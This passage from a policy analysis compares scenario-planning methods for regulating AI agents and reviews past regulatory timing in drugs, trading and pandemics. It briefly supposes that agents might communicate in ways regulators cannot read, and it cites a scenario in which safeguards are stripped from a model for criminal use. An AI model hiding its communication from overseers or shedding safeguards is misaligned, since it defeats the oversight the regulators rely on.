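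The low end of the axis may also be too low. GO-Science set its minimum scores at the lowest plausible outcomes for 2030, and even there AI is substantially more capable than in mid-2026 and widely used. The comparison with the ICO is inexact, because GO-Science scores the best AI systems of any kind while the ICO considers how well agents work in practice. Still, if GO-Science is right, an agent little better than an early-2026 chatbot is barely plausible by 2030. Anyone reusing the ICO's grid should first raise the bottom of both axes.

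### Does capability drive adoption?

GO-Science generally assumes that adoption rises with capability, because more reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. Its scores for the two have a correlation of about 0.67 across the five scenarios, and no scenario combines high capability with low adoption. The planners picked these scenarios by hand, so the correlation reflects their expectations and is not evidence of how capability and adoption are actually related. If the true correlation were 0.67, the formula above would give "Agents in waiting" a chance of about 8%.

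The ICO has a reasonable case for keeping a scenario in which agents are highly capable but little used. Some technologies never become popular because they have security flaws, too little demand or no workable business model. Others spread slowly because businesses, social norms or laws have to change first. The ICO points out that even generative AI without agents has seen little use in safety-critical work, where organisations prefer simpler models. GO-Science also accepts that high capability could coexist with low adoption, particularly if access is restricted or legal and cultural barriers persist. It cites evidence from Anthropic that people use AI for only a fraction of the work AI could feasibly do.

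The two axes are therefore probably correlated, but not so strongly that the mismatched cells are useless. Those cells may matter even if agents eventually become both capable and common. If the technology improves before people adopt it, the world will pass through something like "Agents in waiting". If companies sell agents before they work well, it will pass through "Just good enough to be everywhere". An 8% chance of ending up in a cell by 2030 is compatible with a much higher chance of spending two years there. Regulators can treat the cells as possible stages as well as endpoints, and ask which would come first and how long it might last.

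### What two axes leave out

The ICO shortlisted market diversity, but it appears in the final scenarios only as a detail of "Ubiquitous agents", where dominant companies might create competition problems. The ICO gives international politics even less attention, although it mentions political barriers to access as a possible reason for low adoption. Its general answer to such omissions is that planners always have to select variables and should choose those that are useful to the decision-maker.

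That is reasonable for geopolitics, which a data protection regulator can do little about, but less convincing for the market. At the same levels of capability and adoption, two companies could supply nearly every agent, or thousands of businesses could run models that anyone can download and modify. In the first case, the ICO could fix many problems by getting the two companies to change their products. In the second, it would have to find and persuade the businesses individually.

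The five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) differ mainly in the speed of AI progress and in how concentrated its development is. In one, progress slows and powerful models spread freely. A research group strips the safeguards from one of these models, and criminals use it to attack shops, logistics companies and local governments. In another, called "Big AI", a handful of firms gain so much control that governments may be unable to challenge them. A competition or cybersecurity regulator would probably learn more from these axes than from the ICO's.

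The Centre for Future Generations, which published the scenarios, developed them using morphological analysis and groups of experts. It warns that its approach may not transfer to other studies. Özcan and colleagues call their axes imprecise and each scenario's position approximate. They use the axes to map the scenarios roughly, whereas the ICO used its axes to create its own scenarios.

### Research on the two-by-two method

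Planners have long disagreed about what the axes are for. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 works on scenarios, describes a study of this question by van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006). They attended more than 20 meetings of a scenario project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research and read its documents.

The project team began by treating the axes as a *backbone*, meaning the two most important driving forces, from which the scenarios would follow. It had consulted stakeholders over several rounds to identify these forces, but most stakeholders rejected the choice of only two. The team then described the axes as a *scaffold*, which would help people build the scenarios in workshops and then be removed. Some members argued for keeping the axes as a *foundation*, partly to be open about how the team had worked and partly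 because some readers would expect to see axes.

The team never settled the matter, and published several documents that treated the axes differently. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt concluded that public bodies with many competing interests may be unable to reach the consensus that textbooks tend to require, and that a project can succeed without it. Their study covers only one project and does not show whether the disagreement made the scenarios worse.

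Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, also found that interpretations of the method vary significantly, even among planners from the same school. They contrast two interpretations, "grid" and "frames", and argue that the method is harder than it looks and that planners should choose an interpretation explicitly. This choice matters for the ICO, which built its scenarios from the axes but also calls rates of adoption an important metric to follow. A vague axis is good enough for prompting stories, but a regulator that wants to measure its position on the axis needs to know what the axis consists of, and would have to split "capability" into its components again.

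Other critics say the method misses surprises. According to the European Environment Agency, Postma and Liebl (2005) argued that it tends to exclude paradoxical developments as inconsistent or impossible. In 1999, an American national security commission examined 20 scenario studies, eleven of which used Shell's method or a variant, and found that all 20 tended to extrapolate current concerns. Schultz, Crews and Lum, who were presenting their own alternative, complain in *Scenarios* that the matrix produces a "flatland" of futures in which planners do not examine present-day worldviews enough.

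This criticism applies less to the ICO's grid than to GO-Science's filter. Weak agents that everyone uses and strong agents that hardly anyone uses are both slightly paradoxical, but the ICO had to describe them because they were two of its four cells. With GO-Science's filter, experts who remove incoherent combinations may also remove a surprising future. Postma and Liebl suggest taking an unlikely future and asking what would have to happen for it to come about, a remedy that works with either method.

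Defenders of the matrix mostly stress its practicality. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* recommends it as a quick, flexible way to make sure that policy holds up in a range of environments. Some evidence supports them. In workshops that Groves and colleagues (2008) ran for water managers in southern California, participants found traditional scenarios the easiest format to understand and explain. They got more useful information for planning from a computer-based method, but found it the hardest to follow. The European Environment Agency also reports a laboratory experiment by the psychologist Paul Schoemaker in which scenarios made people less overconfident, as measured by the range of values they thought possible.

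Schoemaker's explanation relies partly on people's tendency to find a more detailed story more believable, which is a fallacy because each added detail makes the story less likely to come true. The ICO's scenarios contain dozens of details, so it would be a mistake to treat them as forecasts. More generally, the European Environment Agency found little compelling evidence for the large claims people make about scenarios. It found no study that had thoroughly checked in retrospect whether scenarios led organisations to more robust strategies.

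### Choosing a method

A basic matrix takes little time to build. In GO-Science's workshop plan, *Scenarios*, participants spend 45 to 60 minutes developing the axes, after an earlier workshop to map the driving forces. The ICO's version took more work, with role play, interviews and twelve trial scenarios, but was still feasible for one regulator. GO-Science's first round was much larger. Its research and expert consultation ran from April to September 2023 and, according to GO-Science, involved over 70 experts. The scenarios report came out about a year and a half later.

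For a single regulator with a clear remit, the matrix is usually the better choice, especially for a technology that changes as fast as agents do. A rough grid that staff redo every year will often be more useful than a thorough set of scenarios that is two years old when published. The longer method is worth the effort when many organisations will share the results, as British government departments do with GO-Science's scenarios. It is also worthwhile before a decision that would be hard to reverse, such as creating a new regulator, if a variable missing from the grid could change which option is best.

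Regulators can also adapt existing scenarios to suit their own decisions. Britain's health department took three of GO-Science's scenarios, assumed high capability in all of them, and reinterpreted the other uncertainties for hospitals and social care. It then checked the results in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others.

Borrowed scenarios can also show whether a matrix needs another axis. For example, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy probably belong in the same cell of the ICO's matrix. If a regulator would want the same rules for agents in both scenarios, two axes are enough for now. If it would want different rules when two companies control the market, it should add market concentration as an axis, at least for the high-adoption scenarios.

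## Testing regulatory options against the scenarios

Scenarios help a regulator only if it has options to test against them. For AI agents, it has roughly three: rely on existing law and wait for evidence, impose binding rules now, or impose light duties now and keep stricter ones ready.

### The case for each option

If regulators wait, agents are still subject to technology-neutral law, which already governs much of what firms do regardless of the tools they use. The DRCF points out that British consumer law applies whether a person or an AI system makes a decision, and that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can rule on breaches itself and fine the firm. In the Canadian case Moffatt v. Air Canada, a tribunal needed no chatbot-specific law to hold the airline responsible for its chatbot's bad advice to a passenger.

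British regulators have publicly taken this approach. By October 2026, the ICO had secured changes to data practices from ten AI developers (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). On agents, the ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". Later that month, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) set out how existing frameworks apply to personal agents. In November, the DRCF (2026) told ministers in a joint letter what its members expect of firms that sell these agents. Waiting also avoids an argument over how to define an agent, which a rule about agents would have to do. The DRCF's March paper did not try to settle on a definition for all four regulators.

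The weakness of relying on existing law is that it needs someone to hold responsible. The DRCF warns that when agents blend data from several sources with no human involved, it may be hard to tell which organisation controls the data and so has to comply. Customers may not know whom to complain to, and if they don't complain, the regulator may never get the evidence it is waiting for.

Binding rules might require a licence for any agent that can spend money, human approval for large payments, and a named company to pay for losses. The best argument for imposing them now is that some harms are already known. GO-Science concludes that AI could do significant damage even without dramatic improvements in capability, for example through cyberattacks or people's dependence on it. Xavier (2026) argues in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that documented harms justify immediate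 safeguards and that emerging ones should be monitored.

The other argument against waiting for evidence is that there may not be enough time. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, a regulator that waited for evidence and then took as long as the EU did over its AI Act would finish too late.

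However, strict rules can lock in mistaken assumptions, as the AI Act did by assuming that products are stable. Some firms told the DRCF that monitoring every step is impractical when many agents work together, and asked regulators to look at outcomes instead. A rule that requires step-by-step supervision might therefore keep useful agents off the market without making the rest much safer.

Under a staged approach, firms would start with light duties, such as keeping logs, reporting serious incidents and giving customers a contact, and would face stricter rules if certain triggers were met. Xavier proposes "if-then" triggers, under which particular capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically lead to independent review, tighter access controls or suspension. Xavier's framework also includes a review every three or six months.

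This approach is attractive because the light duties would produce evidence. The DRCF lists the records that let a firm see what its agents are doing, including logs of users' interactions, traces of which agent did what, and counts of use. If firms had to keep these records and share summaries, a regulator could see which scenario was approaching. But Xavier's article synthesizes other work and does not test the framework. Staged rules also depend on someone noticing in time, so the design of the trigger is crucial. If nobody drafts the second stage, the regulator has in effect chosen to wait.

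### Stress testing, backcasting and shocks

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) recommends three exercises for using scenarios. In one, *stress testing* (also called wind tunnelling), a team checks how each option would perform in every scenario. Participants split into groups, one for each scenario. Each group imagines that its scenario has come true, labels every option robust, redundant or in need of modification, and gives its reasons. The groups then combine their verdicts in a table, with options down the side and scenarios across the top.

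One option is a rule that a person must approve any agent purchase over £100. The group working on "Scarce, simple agents" would probably call it redundant, since few agents would be making payments. In "Just good enough to be everywhere" it looks robust, because agents make frequent mistakes and their users would catch some of them. The "Agents in waiting" group might want to modify it, because a specialist whose reliable agent places hundreds of orders a day would gain little from approving each one. The rule also needs modification in "Ubiquitous agents", where people would approve purchases without reading the details. It is therefore a good candidate to hold in reserve until weak agents start to spread.

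An option that works in every scenario can go ahead. If it works in only some, the team can keep it as a contingency plan or modify it and test it again. *Policy Stress-testing* (2024), a worksheet for facilitators, sets aside one hour for testing in a session of under two and a half hours. With three options, each group would spend 20 minutes on each. The Government Office for Science accepts that one workshop is "rough and ready" and that a complex policy may need several.

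*Backcasting* starts from a future the team wants and works backwards to the present. Suppose a regulator wants every customer in 2030 to be able to find out which company is responsible for an agent's purchase. For that to happen, firms must keep compatible records, and before they can, someone must write a technical standard. The team puts these events on a timeline and scores each as wholly, partly or not at all within its control. For events outside its control, such as American developers adopting the standard, it works out who controls them and how to influence those people.

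Backcasting can identify a necessary step that was not on anyone's list of options and that stress testing may miss. It takes four to five hours over two workshops. In a 90-minute version, one group plans forwards and another plans backwards, without seeing each other's work, and then they compare timelines. The risk for a regulator is that choosing a preferred future is partly a political decision, which Parliament may not have given the regulator the job of making.

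In *shock testing*, officials consider what would happen if an assumption failed. GO-Science describes three kinds of shock: the failure of a policy they expected to work, the end of a trend they expected to continue, and an event they didn't expect. In its example of a failed policy, government and leading developers agree on a set of safety checks, but the checks break down because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system in every possible use.

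Staged rules could face a similar shock. The DRCF thinks agents may develop faster ways of communicating than ordinary language. Firms could then keep all the required logs, but the regulator might be unable to read them. Any regulator relying on early evidence should consider what it would do if that evidence were no longer available.

### How a health department and four regulators used scenarios

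Britain's Department of Health and Social Care borrowed three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and treated high AI capability as given in all of them. According to GO-Science, the department reasoned that advanced AI would exist in any case, and that the strategic question was how the country would deploy it, govern it and capture its value. The department then extended each scenario further into the future to put the health system under more extreme conditions.

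It also rewrote the remaining uncertainties as choices that a health system faces. Global cooperation now included the question of whether Britain would build its AI or buy it, and adoption included whether hospitals would develop their own capability or get locked into one supplier's platform. Staff examined all three futures under the same headings, including the workforce, patients' experience and equity, so that they could compare them.

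Fixing one variable lets a small team go deeper on the others, but it also means the department cannot use these scenarios to test what happens if AI performs worse than expected. A hospital that reorganised its wards around agents that turned out to be mediocre would be in serious trouble, and none of the three scenarios covers that case. If a regulator of agents took the same approach, it would drop both of the ICO's low-capability scenarios, including the one in which careless deployment does the most damage.

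The DRCF used the ICO's grid to test how regulators' powers and remits interact, which a single regulator's stress test would miss. At a workshop, experts from its four member regulators examined each future for "synergy", where overlapping powers might let regulators save effort by cooperating, and "friction", where their remits seem to conflict.

Data is a likely source of disagreement between competition and data protection regulators. Firms and other respondents to the DRCF's call for views wanted customers to be able to move their data between agents, because otherwise the companies that already hold the data may dominate the market. But data protection law requires an agent to use only the personal data its task needs. These aims are compatible if the customer moves a limited set of data for a clear purpose, though the regulators might set that limit differently.

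The workshop participants and outside respondents considered data protection and cybersecurity important whatever the level of capability or adoption, so work on those two subjects is unlikely to be wasted. But the DRCF arranged its paper by theme instead of by scenario, which makes it hard for outsiders to see which conclusions depend on which scenario.

### Comparing options by regret

Labels such as "robust" do not show how much worse one option is than another. One way to compare them is by *regret*, the gap between what an option costs in a scenario and what the best available option would have cost there:

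regret = cost of the option in a scenario − lowest cost of any option in that scenario

The scores below are illustrative. They run from 0 (best) to 10 (worst) and combine harm to the public, the cost of compliance and the loss of useful agents. The regret is in brackets after each score.

| Option | Scarce, simple agents | Just good enough to be everywhere | Agents in waiting | Ubiquitous agents | Largest regret |
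|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 (0) | 9 (5) | 4 (1) | 10 (7) | 7 |
| Strict rules now | 6 (5) | 4 (0) | 7 (4) | 3 (0) | 5 |
| Staged rules | 2 (1) | 5 (1) | 3 (0) | 5 (2) | 2 |

Waiting does best if agents stay scarce, since there is little harm to prevent, but very badly if they spread. Strict rules do best in both high-adoption scenarios but badly in the other two, where firms pay to comply and useful agents go unused. Staged rules do best in only one scenario, but they are never more than two points from the best option. A regulator that wants to minimize its largest possible shortfall from the best option, a rule decision theorists call *minimax regret*, would choose staged rules.

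That result assumes that the regulator brings in the stricter rules on time. If it detects the change late and the cost of staged rules in "Ubiquitous agents" rises from 5 to 9, their largest regret becomes 6. Strict rules are then the better choice on this measure, with a largest regret of 5.

Minimax regret suits deep uncertainty because it needs no probabilities, but a single bad outcome in the table can determine the choice. Even with late detection, a regulator that gave all four scenarios equal weight would still prefer staged rules, which have an average cost of 4.75 against 5 for strict rules. Which method is better depends on whether the regulator can accept a bad outcome in one scenario in return for good outcomes in others, which it probably can't if the harm would be irreversible.

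### Robust decision making

*Robust decision making* extends this kind of test from a few scenarios to thousands. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out the approach in the 2003 RAND study that described deep uncertainty. Analysts start with a candidate policy and a computer model of the problem. They run the model with many combinations of assumptions and pick out the runs in which the policy does badly. Then they look for what those runs have in common, change the policy to deal with it, and run the model again.

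Analysts using this approach ask which assumptions would make a policy fail, instead of agreeing on their assumptions first and then looking for the best policy, as they usually do. People who disagree about how likely fast adoption is may still agree that a policy would fail if adoption were fast, and they can then discuss how to protect the policy.

The regret table allows a very small version of this. Suppose that every three months of delay adds one point to the cost of staged rules in "Ubiquitous agents", so that a cost of 9 corresponds to a delay of one year. Staged and strict rules tie at a cost of 8, which corresponds to nine months. Staged rules would therefore be the better choice only if the regulator can bring in the stricter ones less than nine months late, a limit it could compare with its own record.

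A full computer version of the method would be hard to justify for AI agents at present, because it needs a model that links rules to harms and nobody has a well-tested one. The method can vary the numbers in a model and compare several models, but it cannot supply a mechanism that nobody has thought of. A regulator could get much of the benefit from a spreadsheet with a high and a low value for each cost. The regulator's board could also follow the calculations more easily than the Californian water managers could follow the computer-based method.

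A policy can also be robust by being easy to change. Sarma and colleagues argue that flexibility matters most when timelines are short and uncertain, and that fixed investments "will not be sufficient" if AI develops faster than people expect.

### Adaptive pathways and the Thames

*Adaptive pathways* is a method for planning those changes in advance. Planners lay out a sequence of measures. For each one they work out the conditions in which it would stop being good enough, which measures could replace it, and how long the replacement would take to prepare. This gives a latest date for the decision:

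decision date = date when the current measure is expected to fail − time needed to prepare the next one

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has used this approach on the Thames Estuary since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates, was almost 40 years old when the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reported that it was nearing its 200th closure. Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, but the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) says it could rise by as much as 1.15 metres by 2100 in a high climate change scenario. Building a new barrier too early would waste a lot of money, but waiting too long could leave London exposed to flooding.

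The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, and people and property on the floodplain. Planners combine the sea level record with projections to judge when to raise existing defences and when to build major new ones, according to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the agency's summary of the first five-year review.

The plan also sets deadlines for decisions and smaller tasks. Under the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency and its partners must choose an option for the barrier's future by 2040 and have it in place by 2070, which allows thirty years for the work. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* gives councils until 2030 to draw up plans for their riversides with local communities, and owners of defences downstream of the barrier until 2040 to adapt them. Planners meanwhile safeguard the land that later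 defences would need, as the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management (TEAM) 2100 programme* describes. This limits how the land can be used now, but it prevents new building from ruling out those defences.

The reviews have changed the plan. The ten-year review found that sea level rise had accelerated over recent decades and that climate change was making defences deteriorate faster, although most were still in good condition (Environment Agency, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*). After completing its first full review of the plan in 2023, the Environment Agency brought the deadline for adapting defences upstream of the barrier forward by 15 years, to 2050, and the decision on the barrier forward from 2050 to 2040. It kept every option for the barrier open (Environment Agency, *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*).

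The dates may change again. The Environment Agency published a summary of its 15-year review in August 2026, according to the update notes on its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that Britain would need a new barrier 20 years earlier than planned, according to a summary by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026). If that means 2050 instead of 2070, a decision in 2040 would leave ten years for the work, so the agency would have to decide sooner.

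The Thames plan is good evidence that a public body can write down in advance what it will monitor, then change its deadlines when the readings change. It doesn't yet show that the method gets large projects built on time, because the main decision has not been made. Sea level is also easier to monitor than AI agents, because gauges measure it directly, no company owns the readings, and a review every five years is frequent enough. The updated plan came two years after the ten-year review, which would be far too slow for agents.

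The safeguarded land is the part most worth copying. For agents, the equivalent would be finishing the slow work early: drafting the stricter rules, consulting on them, and getting any missing legal powers from Parliament. Late detection then delays the stricter rules by months instead of years. A regulator that lacks the powers and has drafted nothing can't really use staged rules, so it should score them lower.

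### Rigged and wasted tests

The scores in the regret table are guesses, though the table can make them look like measurements. They also depend on value judgements, such as treating one point of lost privacy as equal to one point of compliance cost, and the totals don't show who bears the losses. GO-Science has teams ask who would gain and who would suffer in each future, and the answers should appear beside the scores. It also helps to have two teams score the options separately, including people who dislike the favoured option, and to publish the score at which the preferred option would change, so that readers can check it against their own estimates. Here, strict rules become preferable if staged rules score above 8 in "Ubiquitous agents".

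An easier way to get the desired answer is to choose scenarios that favor it, which requires no change to the scores. If the regulator keeps only the two high-adoption futures, strict rules have zero regret and perform best, even with perfect detection. If it keeps only the two low-adoption futures, waiting ties with staged rules. Dropping the two low-capability futures leaves staged rules ahead, but nobody could know that without scoring all four. The Government Office for Science tells groups not to change a scenario to make a policy work better. Regulators should not select scenarios for that purpose either, and ideally the set should be fixed before anyone proposes a policy.

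Under minimax regret, adding a bad option can also change the winner, a flaw that a determined official could exploit. In the version with late detection, strict rules win. Suppose the regulator also considers a plan to subsidise agents, which costs 5 if agents are scarce, nothing in "Agents in waiting", and 10 in both high-adoption futures. The plan's largest regret is 7, so nobody would choose it. But it lowers the best available cost in "Agents in waiting" to zero, which raises the largest regret of strict rules from 5 to 7. Staged rules then win again, with a largest regret of 6. A regulator should therefore remove options it would never choose before calculating regret, and check whether removing any others changes the winner.

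Perhaps the most common failure is that the exercise changes nothing. The sample table in the Government Office for Science's toolkit shows how easily this happens. It tests three policy options against four scenarios, and each option is robust in at least one scenario and needs modification in at least one other. Under the toolkit's rules, no option can go ahead as it stands, but none fails in every scenario, so the team would leave with the same three options it brought. The labels contribute to this because the most negative one is "redundant", and none covers a policy that would do harm.

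The remedy is to agree before the workshop what result would eliminate an option. In the example, the regulator might decide to drop any option with a largest regret above 6. Waiting has a largest regret of 7 whether or not detection is late, so the regulator would drop it. It could then focus on the choice between strict and staged rules, which depends mainly on how early it can tell that agents are spreading.

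## Has foresight led to timely intervention? The record in earlier technologies

Staged rules did best in the regret table, provided the regulator brought in the stricter ones on time. Governments have faced the same problem of timing with fertility treatment, new drugs, computerised share trading and pandemics. Their record is a better guide to whether a regulator will act on time than the deadlines it sets.

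### Judging whether action was timely

Judging each case requires four dates: the first clear warning, the decision to act, the day people had to obey the new rule, and the first serious harm the rule could have prevented. Action was timely if people had to obey the rule before that harm occurred. A quick decision is not enough, because a law can take years to apply after a parliament passes it.

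A timely intervention may follow a foresight report without being caused by it. The best evidence that the report mattered is a decision that openly relied on it. If officials had already published their plans when the report came out, it probably changed the details at most.

It is harder to choose which cases to examine, because people remember disasters that followed a warning more readily than harms that a rule prevented. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to cut their use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The environmental health network CHE (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. That may be one of the great successes of regulation, but the figures come from models, and nobody can identify the people who would have fallen ill.

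According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Syracuse University professor Allan Mazur studied 31 health scares from Edward Lawless's earlier list of public controversies between 1948 and 1971. Lawless chose cases because they were controversial, so his list should contain a fairer mix of true and false alarms than a collection of famous disasters. It still leaves out warnings that never caused a controversy.

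The cases below don't come from a list like that. They left unusually good records, so officials probably took them more seriously than most.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA of their own. Faults in this DNA can pass from mother to child and cause serious or fatal diseases. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the main DNA from the mother's egg, or from an embryo, into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria.

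British law allowed clinics to use only eggs and embryos with unaltered DNA. According to the HFEA, Britain's fertility regulator, the law also let Parliament make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease by passing regulations. The government therefore didn't need a new act.

The HFEA's scientific advisory committee considered the technique in May 2010. That November the UK government received a request to make the exception, and in February 2011 the health secretary asked the HFEA to review the science. An independent panel reported in April 2011, March 2013 and June 2014. The government announced in June 2013 that it would draft regulations, saying it relied on the HFEA's public consultation and the panel's views. It asked for comments on the draft in February 2014, as the HFEA's *Third scientific review* records.

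According to the HFEA's report *UK's independent expert panel recommends cautious adoption of mitochondrial donation in treatment*, Parliament passed the regulations in February 2015 and the new framework took effect that October, but the HFEA advised clinics not to apply until it had considered a fourth review. It approved the treatment in December 2016. By July 2025, doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births.

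The rules took effect almost five and a half years after the committee's discussion but before any British clinic offered the treatment, so they count as a success by the test above. That timing was almost inevitable, because the treatment was already banned and no clinic could legally start until Parliament acted. Most technologies, including AI agents, are legal until someone restricts them, so their regulators have to keep up with the market.

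The long process also made families wait longer for treatment. Before the parliamentary vote, Jeremy Farrar, then head of the medical charity the Wellcome Trust, told the Science Media Centre that Britain had spent seven years on an "exemplary" evaluation and that parents should not have to wait any longer. By late 2016 there were reports of babies born abroad with the same technique under very different oversight, according to the Science Media Centre's *Report of Fourth HFEA Independent Science Review Panel on Mitochondrial Donation*.

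The HFEA's reviews clearly influenced the outcome, since the government said it relied on them. There is less reason to think the committee's early discussion influenced it, because the researchers who wanted to offer the treatment would presumably have asked for permission anyway.

The regulator's scanning does have one feature worth copying, which is the close link between identifying an issue and acting on it. *Prioritisation of issues* (Quinn, 2017), presented for the committee's February 2017 meeting, set out the high-priority issues with recommendations for work on them and asked whether members needed outside advisers to do that work.

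### New psychoactive drugs in the EU

Chemists can often get around a drug ban by slightly changing a molecule. In 1997 the EU set up an early warning system to detect the new substances. It is the first of three steps, followed by a risk assessment and then a possible ban, according to *The EU Early Warning System on new psychoactive substances (NPS)* from the EMCDDA, the EU's drugs agency at the time.

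A reform that took effect in November 2018 shortened the deadlines. EMCDDA's *New legislation published today to bring faster response to new drugs* lists them:

- After the agency's initial report on a substance, the European Commission has two weeks to ask for a risk assessment.
- The agency has six weeks to deliver it.
- If the Commission proposes a ban, the Council of the EU and the European Parliament have two months to agree or refuse.
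- Once the ban enters into force, member states have six months to apply it. They used to have twelve.

Those periods add up to about ten months, plus any time the Commission takes to prepare its proposal.

Actual bans have taken longer. MDMB-CHMICA, a drug that imitates cannabis, was the first synthetic cannabinoid to go through a risk assessment, according to EMCDDA's *Interactive timeline. 25 years of the EU Early Warning System*. The assessment was in July 2016, the EU's decision took effect in March 2017, and member states had until March 2018 to apply it, almost 20 months after the assessment. After the reform, the agency assessed the stimulants 3-MMC and 3-CMC together in November 2021. Their ban entered into force in August 2022, and member states had until February 2023 to apply it, 15 months after the assessment.

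In these two examples, all the time saved came from the shorter deadline for member states. The stage between the assessment and the EU ban grew from about seven months to nine. Two examples can't establish an average, but they show why a regulator should time the whole process instead of adding up its legal deadlines.

The number of new drugs is also a problem. The EMCDDA detected 66 for the first time in 2016, more than one a week, and was monitoring over 620, up from around 350 three years earlier. A process that takes more than a year cannot handle that many one by one. The reform therefore allowed the agency to assess several substances with similar chemical structures in one report (EMCDDA's *New legislation, bringing faster response to new drugs, applies from today*).

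The system is only partly timely by the four-date test. It detects substances already in circulation, so some users may be harmed before any ban, though a ban can still protect later users. Faster bans may not reduce total harm, because some people will switch to a newer drug. But the link between warning and decision is unusually strong, because EU law requires each institution to respond to the previous step.

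### High-speed share trading

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes, in what became known as the Flash Crash. By then, computers were placing many trades far faster than any person could. The British government commissioned its Foresight programme to study computer trading.

The Government Office for Science's *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2012) looked ten years ahead. It had a powerful sponsor in the Treasury and drew on 150 experts from more than 20 countries, according to the UK government's *Foresight report on computer trading shows benefits to financial markets*.

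IR Magazine's *High frequency trading lowers transaction costs while leading to periods of instability* (2012) summarises the study's findings. High-frequency trading, the fastest kind, accounted for 30% of trades in Britain and 60% in the United States. It had lowered investors' costs and made shares easier to buy and sell, but had also led to periods of instability. The study recommended global oversight, and regulation that covered software engineering as well as trading.

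The EU's main rules on the subject are in a law called MiFID II, which requires firms to test their trading algorithms and exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. The European Commission proposed it in October 2011, and the EU adopted it in May 2014. It applied from January 2018, a year later than planned. That was more than five years after the Foresight report and almost eight after the Flash Crash.

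The report cannot have prompted the rules that followed it, because the Commission had published its proposal a year before the report came out. The study took two years, so its early findings may have reached the Commission in time to influence the proposal, and the final report may have affected the negotiations. The Flash Crash is a more likely cause of the decision to regulate.

Germany's own law on high-frequency trading took effect in May 2013, more than four years before the EU's rules applied, so faster action was possible. A single government can usually move faster than the EU, but rules in one country may have little effect on a market that crosses borders.

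It is also debatable whether the Foresight report counts as an early warning, because by 2012 the technology already handled nearly a third of British trades and the best-known accident had happened. The report was probably most valuable for weighing benefits against risks at a time when many people wanted to punish the industry. That work is useful, but it is easier than spotting a problem before it occurs.

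### Pandemic planning and Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day flu pandemic rehearsal with more than 950 participants. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, examined the exercise and what became of its findings.

The scenario was set in the seventh week of a pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons, and one of its main conclusions was that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". This clear warning came more than three years before Covid-19.

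At first the government responded quickly. In February 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, told a subcommittee of the National Security Council that pandemic flu was the greatest risk the country faced. The subcommittee agreed that planners should consider different kinds of pandemic, the benefits of keeping non-essential workers at home, and more radical ways to control transmission. A Pandemic Flu Readiness Board began the follow-up in March, but its work plan included none of those three subjects.

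In August 2017 the official in charge of civil emergencies warned that the programme lacked resources. The deadline for the work slipped from early 2018 to early 2019. The subcommittee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. According to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*, the Inquiry found that the government had put preparations for a no-deal Brexit ahead of the Cygnus recommendations. The board met again on 23 January 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading in China.

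Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that he had been reassured to hear about the board because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". So the follow-up board may have done some harm by giving ministers the impression that someone was dealing with the problem.

Even if the government had acted on every Cygnus lesson, Britain would have been poorly prepared for Covid-19. The exercise considered only flu, and because it began in the seventh week of the imagined pandemic, participants could not practise stopping the first outbreaks. A smaller exercise called Alice, held in February 2016, was more relevant because it concerned MERS, which is caused by another coronavirus. It led to twelve actions, including a plan to scale up testing, a briefing on South Korea's recent MERS outbreak, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The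 health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It did some of the work, but not the briefing or the planning for quarantine.

South Korea's own experience had a much larger effect. After its 2015 MERS outbreak, the country expanded its isolation facilities and built a network of public and private laboratories that could scale up testing. In January 2020 it could detect and isolate cases of Covid-19 quickly. Britain had seen the same reports but had not had a MERS outbreak. Hallett found that the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which turned out to be mild, had given British governments a false sense of security.

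One part of the follow-up to Cygnus did prove useful. The board's plan included a draft bill for a flu pandemic, and the government based the Coronavirus Act on it, which Parliament passed in less than a week in March 2020. By contrast, officials had to build the national infection survey from scratch. Britain had a scheme for "hibernated" research projects, which scientists design in advance and start when an outbreak occurs, but it committed only about £3.8 million to them from 2009 to January 2020. Such preparations, like safeguarding land along the Thames, cost little compared with what they make possible later.

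Few outsiders knew about the lack of progress, so few could complain about it. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court, and did not hear of Exercise Alice until 2022. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, Hallett recommends that governments publish the findings of each exercise within three months and, within six months, an action plan that states who will do what.

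### Late lessons and false alarms

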